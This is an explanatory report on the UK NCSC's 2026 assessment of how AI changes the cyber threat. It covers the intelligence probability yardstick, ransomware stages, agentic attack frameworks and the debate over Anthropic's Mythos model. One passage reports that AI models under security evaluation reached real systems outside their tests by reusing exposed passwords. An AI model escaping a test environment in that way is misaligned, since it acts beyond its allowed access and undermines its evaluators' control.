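# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2026 assessment of AI and the cyber threat

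## What the NCSC published and how to read its language

On 3 November 2026 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that artificial intelligence (AI) is already beginning to reshape the threat from cyber attacks. It judged AI unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors (the states, criminal groups and individuals that attack computer systems), but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

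The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It publishes security advice for households, companies and the public sector, warns organisations when it sees signs that someone has broken into their systems, and helps the victims of more serious attacks. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to the end of August 2026, of which 337 needed its support. The NCSC rated 80 of those as nationally significant, its category for the more serious incidents it helps to manage.

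The forecasts come from a team called NCSC Assessment. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the team combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open (publicly available) sources, and takes advice from experts in government, industry and partner countries. Being able to combine secret intelligence with published work gives the team an advantage over outside researchers, but it also means that nobody outside government can fully check the forecasts. Readers usually cannot tell whether a particular judgement rests on classified material or on published work that anyone could dispute. The team's previous assessment of AI, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), contains several pages of judgements without citing the evidence for any of them.

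A fully referenced version of the assessment probably exists. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets common standards for intelligence analysts across the UK government. PHIA (2025) asks them to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and on any evidence that contradicts it. Analysts must also resist pressure to shape their findings to suit a policy. These rules make careless work less likely, but the audit takes place inside government. The public can instead compare the forecasts with later events, and the exact wording matters a good deal for that comparison.

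### The documents of November 2026

News reports tended to run several NCSC publications together. They differ in purpose:

- The Annual Review 2026, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, covers the NCSC's tenth year, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. The NCSC published it on 3 November.
- The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is the Annual Review's chapter on AI and the source of the central judgement. It belongs to a larger part of the review, the NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026), which also looks back over a decade of attacks.
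- *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* accompanies the review as a separate assessment. In it the NCSC examines current trends in the use of AI by attackers and projects the threat to 2028.
- In *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive presented the review on the day of publication.

The assessment contains forecasts in the formal language of intelligence analysts. The Annual Review contains forecasts too, but it is also an account of the agency's year for a wide audience. Horne's speech was meant to persuade organisations to spend money on security, so it is likely to put the danger strongly. He argued that many of them had got away with cheap technology for decades and would have to answer for it if food or electricity ran short.

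### The probability yardstick

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood in a fixed set of phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. The official version is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
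| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest a precision that they do not have. The ranges stop readers from supplying their own meanings. PHIA chose the terms using academic research, so that they would match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The yardstick also keeps analysts from writing only that something "might" happen, which no outcome could disprove. The scale has gaps, such as the one between 20% and 25%, and no term for exactly even odds. Because the boundaries are approximate, the gaps mainly serve to separate neighbouring terms.

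The NCSC states in both *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from January 2024, and its May 2025 assessment that the assessment team uses the yardstick every time it makes an assessment, judgement or prediction. Applying the yardstick to the Annual Review takes a small inference, because the review is not itself an intelligence assessment. The inference seems safe, since the NCSC issued the review and the assessment together and used the same vocabulary in both.

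On that reading, the judgement that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors leaves a 25 to 35% chance that it will. A prudent government would plan for an outcome with that probability, even though "unlikely" is often a polite "no" in everyday speech. The figure applies only to a fundamental change. Some smaller shift in what attackers want must be at least as probable, but the sentence gives no estimate for that.

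"Highly likely" puts the chance that AI makes hostile operations faster, larger and more efficient at about 80 to 90%. The percentage does not measure the size of the increase. The judgement would be true whether the number of attacks rose by a tenth or tenfold, although a hospital or a power company would prepare very differently for the two. The central sentence also gives no date, so it does not fully meet PHIA's standards, which call for judgements that events could contradict, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Readers can reasonably assume the 2028 timeframe of the accompanying assessment.

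Likelihood is also different from confidence, which describes how sound and stable the basis of a judgement is. UK analysts can rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. PHIA tells them to consider the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. Two events can both be "highly likely" even if one estimate rests on years of good data and the other could change next month. The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 gave no confidence ratings, but it included a warning that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise" was likely, which on the yardstick means a 55 to 75% chance. Readers may take that as a sign that the other percentages could change.

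### How the wording changes as it travels

Press officers and journalists do not keep to the yardstick, so one forecast from the Annual Review was reported with several degrees of certainty. As Constantin reported it, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware (malicious software) in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, health and finance. "Highly likely" means a chance of 80 to 90%. The headline of *Cyber chief*, an NCSC press release for the launch, has the UK "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years, and omits both the probability and the narrower reference to ransomware.

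Newspapers made similar changes. The headline of The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) makes the forecast sound almost certain, though the article gives the original "highly likely". AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) overstates the forecast in its headline, which presents the attacks as certain, and understates it in its opening sentence, which says the UK "will likely face" them. "Likely" on the yardstick means only 55 to 75%.

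The date is also imprecise, because "by 2028" could mean before the year begins, about fourteen months after the NCSC published the review, or before it ends, nearly a year later. The press release's "within two years" fits the later reading better.

Horne himself used both kinds of language. In extracts that The Straits Times printed before the speech, he said China was "highly likely" to intend to use AI against British infrastructure, which is yardstick language. He also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not one of the seven terms. Although it sounds a little like "realistic possibility", nobody can confidently convert it into a percentage, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the same kind of forecast.

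### Combining several judgements

Anyone who builds an argument out of several NCSC judgements has to combine their probabilities, and the total drops faster than most people expect. Take three claims that are each 85% likely, the middle of the range for "highly likely". Suppose that they are independent, so that the truth of one makes the others neither more nor less probable. The chance that all three are true is then

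0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. Three claims that are each "highly likely" make a story that is merely "likely". With 80% for each claim the result is 51%, and with 90% it is 73%.

Judgements about one subject are seldom independent, however. The same analysts make them from overlapping sources, and several may depend on a single condition, such as whether AI models go on improving. In a made-up example, there is a 90% chance that models keep improving. If they do, each of three claims has a 94% chance of being true, and if they do not, each has a 4% chance. Each claim alone is still 85% likely (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.85). But because the claims tend to be true or false together, the chance that all three are true rises to about 75%, and the chance that all three are false rises from about 0.3% under independence to about 9%. An assessment full of connected judgements is therefore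 more likely to be entirely right, and far more likely to be entirely wrong, than if its judgements were independent.

A claim can also be less likely to hold when another does. The chance that all three hold may then be below 61%, but if each claim has an 85% chance of holding, the combined chance cannot be below 55%.

The central judgement concerns speed, scale and efficiency. The grammar suggests that "highly likely" covers all three together. If so, each alone must be at least that probable. The three are connected, because a tool that shortens the work on each victim also lets the same group attack more victims.

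### From first access to ransom demand

An ordinary criminal attack illustrates most of the technical terms the NCSC uses. A gang that targets a company distributing food to supermarkets, for example, first needs a way into its systems. According to the review's figures, as Constantin reported them, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited an application exposed to the public internet, exploited a remote access service, misused a valid account, or sent phishing messages, which trick staff into giving away passwords or opening a harmful file.

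The distributor has a website where shops place orders. The software behind it contains a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, or "exploit". The software's maker has found the flaw and issued a patch, an update that removes it. The distributor has not installed the patch because doing so would take the ordering system offline for an evening. Such delays have become more dangerous. The NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk to days by May 2025.

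If the gang had found the flaw before the maker could offer a fix, it would have had a zero-day. Even a company that installs every update immediately is exposed to a zero-day, and has to rely on other defences to notice or contain the intruder. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and the attackers' chances depend on finding systems that have not yet been updated. Most successful attacks in the review year relied on familiar methods, including known flaws in internet-facing systems.

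The gang now controls one machine, which is rarely worth much in itself. The gang uses it to look for passwords and routes to more important systems, and copies customer records and payroll files. It also looks for the backups, since a company that can restore its data has less reason to pay. It releases the ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that attackers can demand payment, only after these steps. Staff then find that the ordering system will not open and see a message demanding money. The gang may also threaten to publish the stolen files, which restoring from backups does not prevent.

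AI can help at many of these points. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using it to research victims, find vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, trick people into granting access, write basic malware and process stolen data. A chatbot is enough for much of this. For example, a criminal can ask one for a convincing email in good English and then send it. An AI agent can do more because it is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, using the result of each step to choose the next. In the attack on the distributor, an agent could do some of the slow work between the first break-in and the ransom demand, such as sorting through thousands of files to find the ones worth stealing. The gang would then have time to pursue other companies in the same week.

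## The NCSC's case that AI speeds up known methods

The gang in this example uses AI to do familiar work faster, and the NCSC expects most hostile use of AI to be like that. In November 2026 it set out its position in about ten judgements across the Annual Review and the accompanying assessment. For several of these, the wording below comes from journalists' reports on the two documents.

| Judgement | Yardstick term | Approximate probability |
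|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a force multiplier for skilled operators | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
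| China intends to use AI against such infrastructure | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Attackers will use AI more to enhance existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities | A comparison, with no term | |
| Attackers will mainly speed up their techniques, and will not hand whole attacks to autonomous systems | None reported | |
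| Attackers will adopt AI unevenly, and people will still have to direct it and check its work | None reported | |
| The structural advantage will remain with defenders | None reported | |

The NCSC is most confident about AI's effect on skilled operators. Constantin reported that the agency considers AI "almost certain" to be a force multiplier for them, meaning that it will let the same number of people achieve more. An experienced intruder already knows which systems matter, recognises a useless result and can repair a tool that fails. If AI takes over the tedious work, the intruder can spend more time on decisions that need experience.

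The NCSC is less sure that speed, scale and efficiency will rise than that skilled people will get more done, perhaps because its central judgement covers all three improvements at once and extends to hostile actors with little skill. That judgement gives no date, but O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that states and criminal gangs will use AI to increase the scale and efficiency of their operations by 2028. These operations include ransomware, the exploitation of software vulnerabilities and social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker.

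How bold the forecast about states is depends heavily on the meaning of "routinely". The NCSC had already judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI for several tasks. A spy agency whose staff draft every phishing message with a chatbot arguably uses AI routinely today, and if that counts, the forecast is very safe. It is bolder if "routinely" means that AI has become a standard part of most operations from start to finish.

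According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press report, the NCSC thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to enhance and scale existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. This judgement ranks two uses of AI without giving a probability for either. If attackers used AI to run a thousand ordinary phishing campaigns and find fifty new vulnerabilities, the judgement would be correct, but the fifty vulnerabilities might do most of the damage. The NCSC has held this view since at least October 2025, when its review, as Insurance Times reported, described attackers as largely using AI to improve existing techniques and seldom to create entirely new ones.

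The agency's views on autonomy, uneven adoption and human supervision are connected. AI models make mistakes, such as reporting a flaw that does not exist or misreading what a machine is for. During a break-in, such an error can set off an alarm and waste months of preparation, so groups with a lot to lose have reason to keep a person in charge. Adoption also depends on a group's money, technical staff and need. A gang that earns a good living from stolen passwords has little reason to rebuild its methods around a new tool, whereas a state service with its own programmers may start at once.

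### What AI saves at each stage of an intrusion

The NCSC says little in its judgements about why AI should make attacks faster or more numerous. The reasons differ because each stage of an attack has its own bottleneck.

An intruder begins by looking for exposed systems. Software that lists machines connected to the internet is decades old and cheap to run, so AI adds little to this step. It takes longer to work out which company owns a machine, what the machine does, and whether anyone still maintains it. The food distributor, for instance, may have bought a smaller rival years ago and inherited a remote access server that nobody remembers. A person would need time to connect that server to the distributor. A model can read company records, job advertisements and technical data about thousands of firms and suggest many such connections. This mainly saves labour, which lets attackers examine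 more firms. Britain and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have already seen some of this. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they wrote in a joint statement of June 2026 that AI was making intrusions more efficient and helping attackers identify weaknesses.

Criminals trying to trick staff used to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending an hour studying an accounts clerk to write something the clerk would believe. AI largely removes that choice, because a model can write a separate message for each recipient using details from public sources. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* lists more convincing phishing among the effects of generative AI that the NCSC described in 2025. AI also reduces the skill needed, since poor English no longer gives the sender away. More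 of the messages succeed, so attacks become more efficient as well as more numerous. A well-written message still has to fool someone, though, and a stolen password is less useful where the company also asks for a code from the employee's phone.

Speed matters most when attackers match known vulnerabilities to targets. An expert can tell from a patch roughly where the flaw is, and AI can shorten the work of developing an exploit from that information. In a May 2025 press release carried by WiredGov, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. Tech Monitor reported that the NCSC expected the few days between disclosure and exploitation to shrink further.

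Once inside a network, intruders often have to adapt their malware, because security products recognise many harmful programs by features found in earlier ones, and a program that worked at one company may fail on another's equipment. Programmers used to make these changes by hand. A model can draft them in minutes, which saves skilled programmers time and somewhat reduces the skill that others need. Someone still has to make sure that the altered program works, which limits the gain. In 2025, according to a summary by the compliance company ISMS.online, the NCSC expected AI to help with basic malware and lead to more attacks, but few novel ones.

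AI may save the most labour in sorting stolen data. In 2025 a ransomware gang that had attacked the education network of West Lothian Council, in Scotland, published 3.3 million files, according to O'Sullivan. There is no suggestion that the gang used AI, but a person who gave each file ten seconds would need about 9,200 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Most gangs would instead search for a few obvious words and miss much of what they had. A model can read every file, in any language, and pick out the medical records or contracts that would do the most harm if published. This gives the gang a stronger extortion threat from the same break-in. The benefit is probably greater still for a spy agency, which often breaks in only to get documents.

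If people still have to direct and check the work, there is a limit to how much faster the whole intrusion can become. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 working days. AI can do 16 days' worth of the work ten times faster, and the other four days consist of human decisions. The new total is

16 ÷ 10 + 4 = 5.6 days

so the intrusion is about 3.6 times faster, although AI sped up most of the work tenfold. Even an infinitely fast model could not bring the total below four days. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by

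1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

The supervision judgement matters to the rest of the NCSC's case because the number of experts limits the number of intrusions as long as each intrusion needs four days of an expert's attention. By the formula, an expert who used to manage one victim in 20 days could manage five, a large but bounded increase. If AI took over the human decisions too, that particular limit would disappear.

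AI also lowers the cost of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes this largely to agentic attack frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. Security testers first built these frameworks for authorised work. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The same NCSC post, from 24 November 2026, also lists persistence as a gain. A human intruder who has failed for two days tends to move on to another target, but an AI agent can keep trying because it costs little to run.

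### Horne's argument about "tech on the cheap"

Horne expects attackers with AI to find a lot to attack because, he says, organisations have spent too little on technology for decades. Some steps in this argument have better evidence than others.

The NCSC's case starts from the claim that the weaknesses are old. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the review's statement that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" and is exposing "years of technical debt". Technical debt is work that an organisation puts off by choosing a quick or cheap solution, and that gets harder the longer it waits. Horne's examples are systems still in use after their makers have stopped supporting them, and upgrades that managers delay to save money. *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology* (Ingham, 2026)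 reports a later BBC interview in which he described companies that had piled one technology on top of another without keeping any of it current. He said the result was complex and hard to secure.

Few people dispute that attackers exploit known weaknesses. Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, lost much of its computer system to ransomware in November 2023. O'Sullivan recalls that public auditors later found that many of the vulnerabilities the attackers used had been on record since 2021–22 and that the council had never fixed them. Martin reports that, according to the review, even hackers with links to states often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which a patch was available. Outside experts quoted in O'Flaherty (2026), *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, warn that businesses will find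 it harder to get away with longstanding weaknesses.

Many organisations got away with leaving known flaws unfixed because attackers had too few skilled people to examine every neglected server in the country. A small company with an old flaw in its ordering system was safe in practice because nobody had a reason to look for it. Security specialists call this security through obscurity and have always advised against relying on it, but for many businesses it was a reasonable risk that saved them money.

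Tolerating vulnerabilities is riskier now that AI makes them easier to find. Horne said attackers can now discover and exploit tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". His evidence comes mostly from defenders. He said large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. In Project DROMOS, the government used advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The project began as a four-week pilot and, after officials extended it to live systems, found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

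These figures support the claim that AI can find flaws in bulk, but they are weaker evidence that attackers will exploit that many. An intruder can exploit many vulnerabilities only with access or settings that he will rarely have. Fixes also now exist for every flaw in Horne's two examples. When he spoke, officials had not seen exploitation rise in step with discovery, although the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

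Horne's argument also covers two kinds of old flaw. The owner of an unpatched server could have read about its flaw and removed it. The thousand flaws in the Linux kernel were unknown, though some had perhaps been in the code for years. The word "tolerated" fits only the first kind, because nobody can tolerate a flaw they don't know about. Even a company with no technical debt has no protection against the second kind until a fix exists. Edinburgh City Council took its site offline in October 2026 after researchers using AI found two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites.

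The distinction matters because the NCSC plays down new vulnerabilities in its list of judgements, while its chief executive uses their discovery as evidence. In Ingham's account of the BBC interview, Horne warned of hackers who use AI to find previously unknown flaws. The two positions are compatible if "existing techniques" refers to the type of attack. Breaking in through a faulty web application is an old technique, even when nobody had noticed the fault before. But on this reading the judgement is less reassuring than it seems, because a zero-day is dangerous even if its type is familiar.

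Horne's account is about responsibility as well as causes. A break-in requires both a weakness and someone who finds it, so it would be equally true to blame the AI that makes weaknesses easy to find. He has a good practical reason to stress the weakness, since a hospital can replace its old servers but has no influence over what AI models can do. But this emphasis puts most of the burden on organisations that buy technology. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, spread the burden more widely in 2025, when he wrote that the industry knew how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to adopt and maintain them were insufficient. A small firm that bought what the market offered could fairly object to being told only that it spent too little.

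The behaviour of AI models gives some support to the emphasis on basics. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Whether enough speed amounts to a change in kind

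A critic could accept all of these judgements and still object to their calm tone, because a large enough change in speed or cost can create a different kind of threat even when the methods stay the same.

Patching is one example. Suppose the food distributor takes 14 days to install each patch. If attackers need 30 days to learn how to use a newly announced flaw, the distributor is always in time. If AI cuts that to 15 days, the distributor is still in time and notices no difference. If AI then cuts it to 10, the distributor is open to attack from day 10 to day 14 after every announcement. The first cut was larger but had no effect, while the second left the distributor regularly exposed even though its patching hadn't changed.

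Lower costs can also make smaller victims worth attacking. An attack for money is worthwhile to a gang if the chance of being paid, multiplied by the amount it can expect, is greater than the cost of the attack. With a 2% chance of payment and a cost of £2,000, a gang needs victims who can pay more than £100,000. If AI reduces the cost to £200, the gang can target anyone who can pay more than £10,000, and there are far more of those victims. The NCSC would be right that AI had not changed the gang's goals, but a primary school or dental practice that was once too small to be worth attacking could become a target.

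The NCSC has given a partial answer in two posts published after the review. In the 24 November post, as Martin reports it, the agency says that AI does not make established security practice obsolete but leaves organisations that neglect it less margin for error. This is similar to the patching example, where the margin shrinks unnoticed until it is gone. The agency also noted that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. It seems to judge whether AI has changed the threat in kind by whether the old defences still work, and it thinks they do.

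A week later, on 1 December, the agency took a different tone in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its summary was that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The post was prompted by a test in which two models broke into the hardest cyber range of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the advice that followed was to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

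Strictly speaking, the posts are consistent. The step change is in what models can do, and the NCSC still advises measures it has recommended for years. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026, which predicted that AI would fundamentally transform cyber capabilities, is also consistent with the November judgement that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals, because capabilities can change completely while goals stay the same.

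But the advice to patch within hours implies more than a faster version of current practice. A company that tests each patch for a week before installing it cannot get down to hours by working harder. It would have to become a different kind of organisation, with automatic updates, systems that can restart without stopping the business, and managers who accept that an update will sometimes break something. On balance the NCSC is right about the methods of attack, but "faster" understates the change some defenders will experience.

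### Experts gain most, and novices still get in

The NCSC's judgement that AI multiplies the abilities of skilled operators suggests that experts benefit most, which is a little hard to reconcile with its older warnings about beginners. In a press release about its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI lowers the barrier to entry for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, who attack computer systems for a political cause. In May 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that more states and other groups would gain access to AI tools for intrusion.

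The NCSC could be right about both claims, because one is about how much a person gains and the other is about the least skill a person needs to take part. Suppose five experts each go from four successful intrusions a year to 16, while a hundred novices each go from none to one. Each expert benefits more, gaining 12 intrusions to a novice's one, but the novices together add 100 intrusions and the experts add 60. In this example, an organisation that prepared only for experts would overlook most of the new attacks, though these would probably be the less damaging ones.

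The agency's wording suggests that how much AI helps an attacker depends on the stage of the intrusion. In its 2024 press release, the NCSC said specifically that AI makes unskilled attackers more effective at gaining access and gathering information. These tasks come early in an intrusion, when a wrong answer from the model has few consequences. If a phishing message fails, the sender tries another. Deeper in a network, mistakes have serious consequences and it takes experience to notice them, so AI is more useful to attackers who can tell when the model is wrong.

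The post of 24 November complicates this somewhat. In it the NCSC observed that the AI agents were using tools that a typical attacker could already get. Beginners, then, were held back by not knowing which tool to use next and by lacking the patience to go on, and rarely by the lack of a tool. An agentic attack framework partly makes up for both shortcomings. The more expert judgement its makers can build into it, the less its users need, and the NCSC's emphasis on skilled operators will hold only as long as people check the results better than the software does.

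### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

The NCSC is also worried about AI used by people who mean no harm. On 7 September 2026 it published a post about "shadow AI". According to Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, the agency defines this as AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. A typical case is an employee who pastes a supplier's contract into a free chatbot to get a summary. The agency believes this exposes sensitive information and so raises the risk of data breaches, lost intellectual property and broken regulations. The post is general guidance, and reports of it give no yardstick term.

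Unless someone has set specific privacy controls, the company behind a consumer AI service may keep what users type or use it to improve the service. The employer cannot see this happening or delete the copy, and may not know that it exists. If criminals later break into the AI company or the employee's account, they get the contract without breaking into the employer's network. AI agents carry an additional risk because they are complex software with their own vulnerabilities.

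The NCSC cited research in which 71% of employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, traces the figure to a Microsoft study of UK employees. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also counts everyone who has used such a tool, a much larger group than those who have put confidential data into one. Even so, it is hard for a large employer to assume that its own staff are an exception. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, warned security teams not to assume they see everything. Woollacott (2026), in *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, reports that the agency wants organisations to find out which tools their staff use.

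Shadow AI is an exception to the claim that AI did not create the weaknesses, because ten years ago nobody could leak a contract to a chatbot. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports another exception from the review itself, which is that the use of AI within critical national infrastructure has given attackers more places to attack. Horne's argument holds for unsupported servers and missing patches, which still account for most of the trouble, but not for the systems that organisations are adding now, some of which will become technical debt.

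## Those who find the assessment too mild and those who find it too alarming

The NCSC's position lies between two others. Some officials and researchers think AI is transforming the nature of attacks, and that "faster and larger" understates the change. Many security practitioners and criminologists think the danger is exaggerated. Most people in both groups made their case before the NCSC published its review in November 2026, so they were arguing with each other more than with the agency.

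### The case that AI is transforming attack

The best-known warning of a transformation is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a call to action from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. Horne and five other senior officials from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued it on 22 June 2026. They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also wrote that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. In November the NCSC wrote "efficiency" instead of "sophistication". Much of the disagreement is about that difference, namely whether AI only helps attackers do the same work with less effort or also lets them do work that used to be too hard.

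The officials did not spell out what would happen within months, and readers interpreted them differently. CyberScoop, in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, took them to mean that the public would get hacking capabilities that AI companies were still restricting. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, understood them to think that nobody can now confine such capabilities to well-meaning users, and agreed, arguing that open-weight models had closed the gap with the leading ones. New Zealand's own National Cyber Security Centre, whose head also signed, described the change in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) as AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale", which is close to what the British agency judged in November. The six officials used no yardstick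 terms and set no end date, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. Three months later Martin wrote that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" remained unclear.

Those who want something more definite usually point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, and chained several vulnerabilities together. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, adds that some of the flaws had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" and did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix the flaws before others found them.

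Chaining flaws matters because modern software has several layers of protection. A browser, for example, keeps each web page in a closed compartment, and an attacker who breaks into the compartment still needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Companies tend to postpone fixing flaws that look harmless by themselves. If a model can easily work out which minor flaws combine into a serious one, postponing those fixes becomes risky.

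The NCSC's calmer judgements also depend on attackers needing unpatched systems and an expert's time for each intrusion, and AI that could act autonomously and discover new flaws would remove both limits. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's NCSC expects advanced models to change the threat to organisations "considerably" for roughly this reason, as criminals will also be able to use the newly found flaws.

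People who expect a transformation disagree about who will benefit. Fox worries that middle powers, countries without leading AI companies of their own, are losing access to a capability of strategic importance. Uren worries instead that everybody will have it. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, leaves the question open. It treats the effect on the financial system as dependent on who gets the best tools, who can pay for the computing power to run them, and what they stand to gain.

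The Five Eyes officials and the NCSC give nearly the same advice. The officials asked organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, control who has access, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They said these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

### Doubts about the discoveries

Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects findings from several researchers who examined Anthropic's examples and were unimpressed. Philo Groves noted that the model's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common security features switched off, and built on results from an earlier Anthropic model. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when his company gave them the vulnerabilities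 Anthropic had highlighted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

The Hugging Face result is weaker than it looks, because a model that someone has pointed to the faulty code has a far easier job than one that must search a whole browser. It is also an odd argument for staying calm. If small, downloadable models can do this work, Anthropic's model is less special, but anyone can already get the capability, as Uren feared.

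Other evidence went against the doubters. On 13 April the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own test results and called the model a step up from its predecessors. The Spectator Australia took this as the end of the claims of hype. By December newer models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. The objections to Anthropic's examples in April may be fair, but they are no longer much help in judging what AI can do.

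### The case that the danger is inflated

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that AI can find new vulnerabilities without causing many more attacks. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, he writes that most commentators on Mythos assume that rapid growth in AI's ability to find flaws must cause equally rapid growth in attacks. If attackers behaved that way, he argues, cheap and fluent chatbots would already have caused a flood of phishing, and cheap voice imitation a flood of telephone fraud. He sees only gradual adoption, although these tools are almost free and need no special skill. Attackers want money or information and choose the easiest way to get it. For most of them that is still a phishing message, a stolen password or a known flaw, so new flaws would not remove any obstacle they face.

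A reader of the essay replied with figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, to which Americans reported $4.2 billion in losses in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. This somewhat weakens Saxe's examples, since a fivefold rise is hard to call gradual. The figures are weaker evidence about AI, because losses were already growing before chatbots became common, and they measure money lost rather than the number of attacks. Saxe's main point still holds, but it concerns most attackers, not all. He asks which groups a model like Mythos would help, and the most likely answer is the small number, such as spy agencies, that go after well-defended targets. Even a modest rise in attacks could therefore include some very serious ones.

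Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl make a similar argument about ransomware in *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They say criminals change their methods when profits fall, and rarely because a new technology has appeared. When ransomware boomed in the late 2010s, the software mostly resembled banking malware that had existed for nearly ten years. The gangs had changed their business by attacking organisations instead of individuals, dividing the work among specialists, and collecting payment in cryptocurrency.

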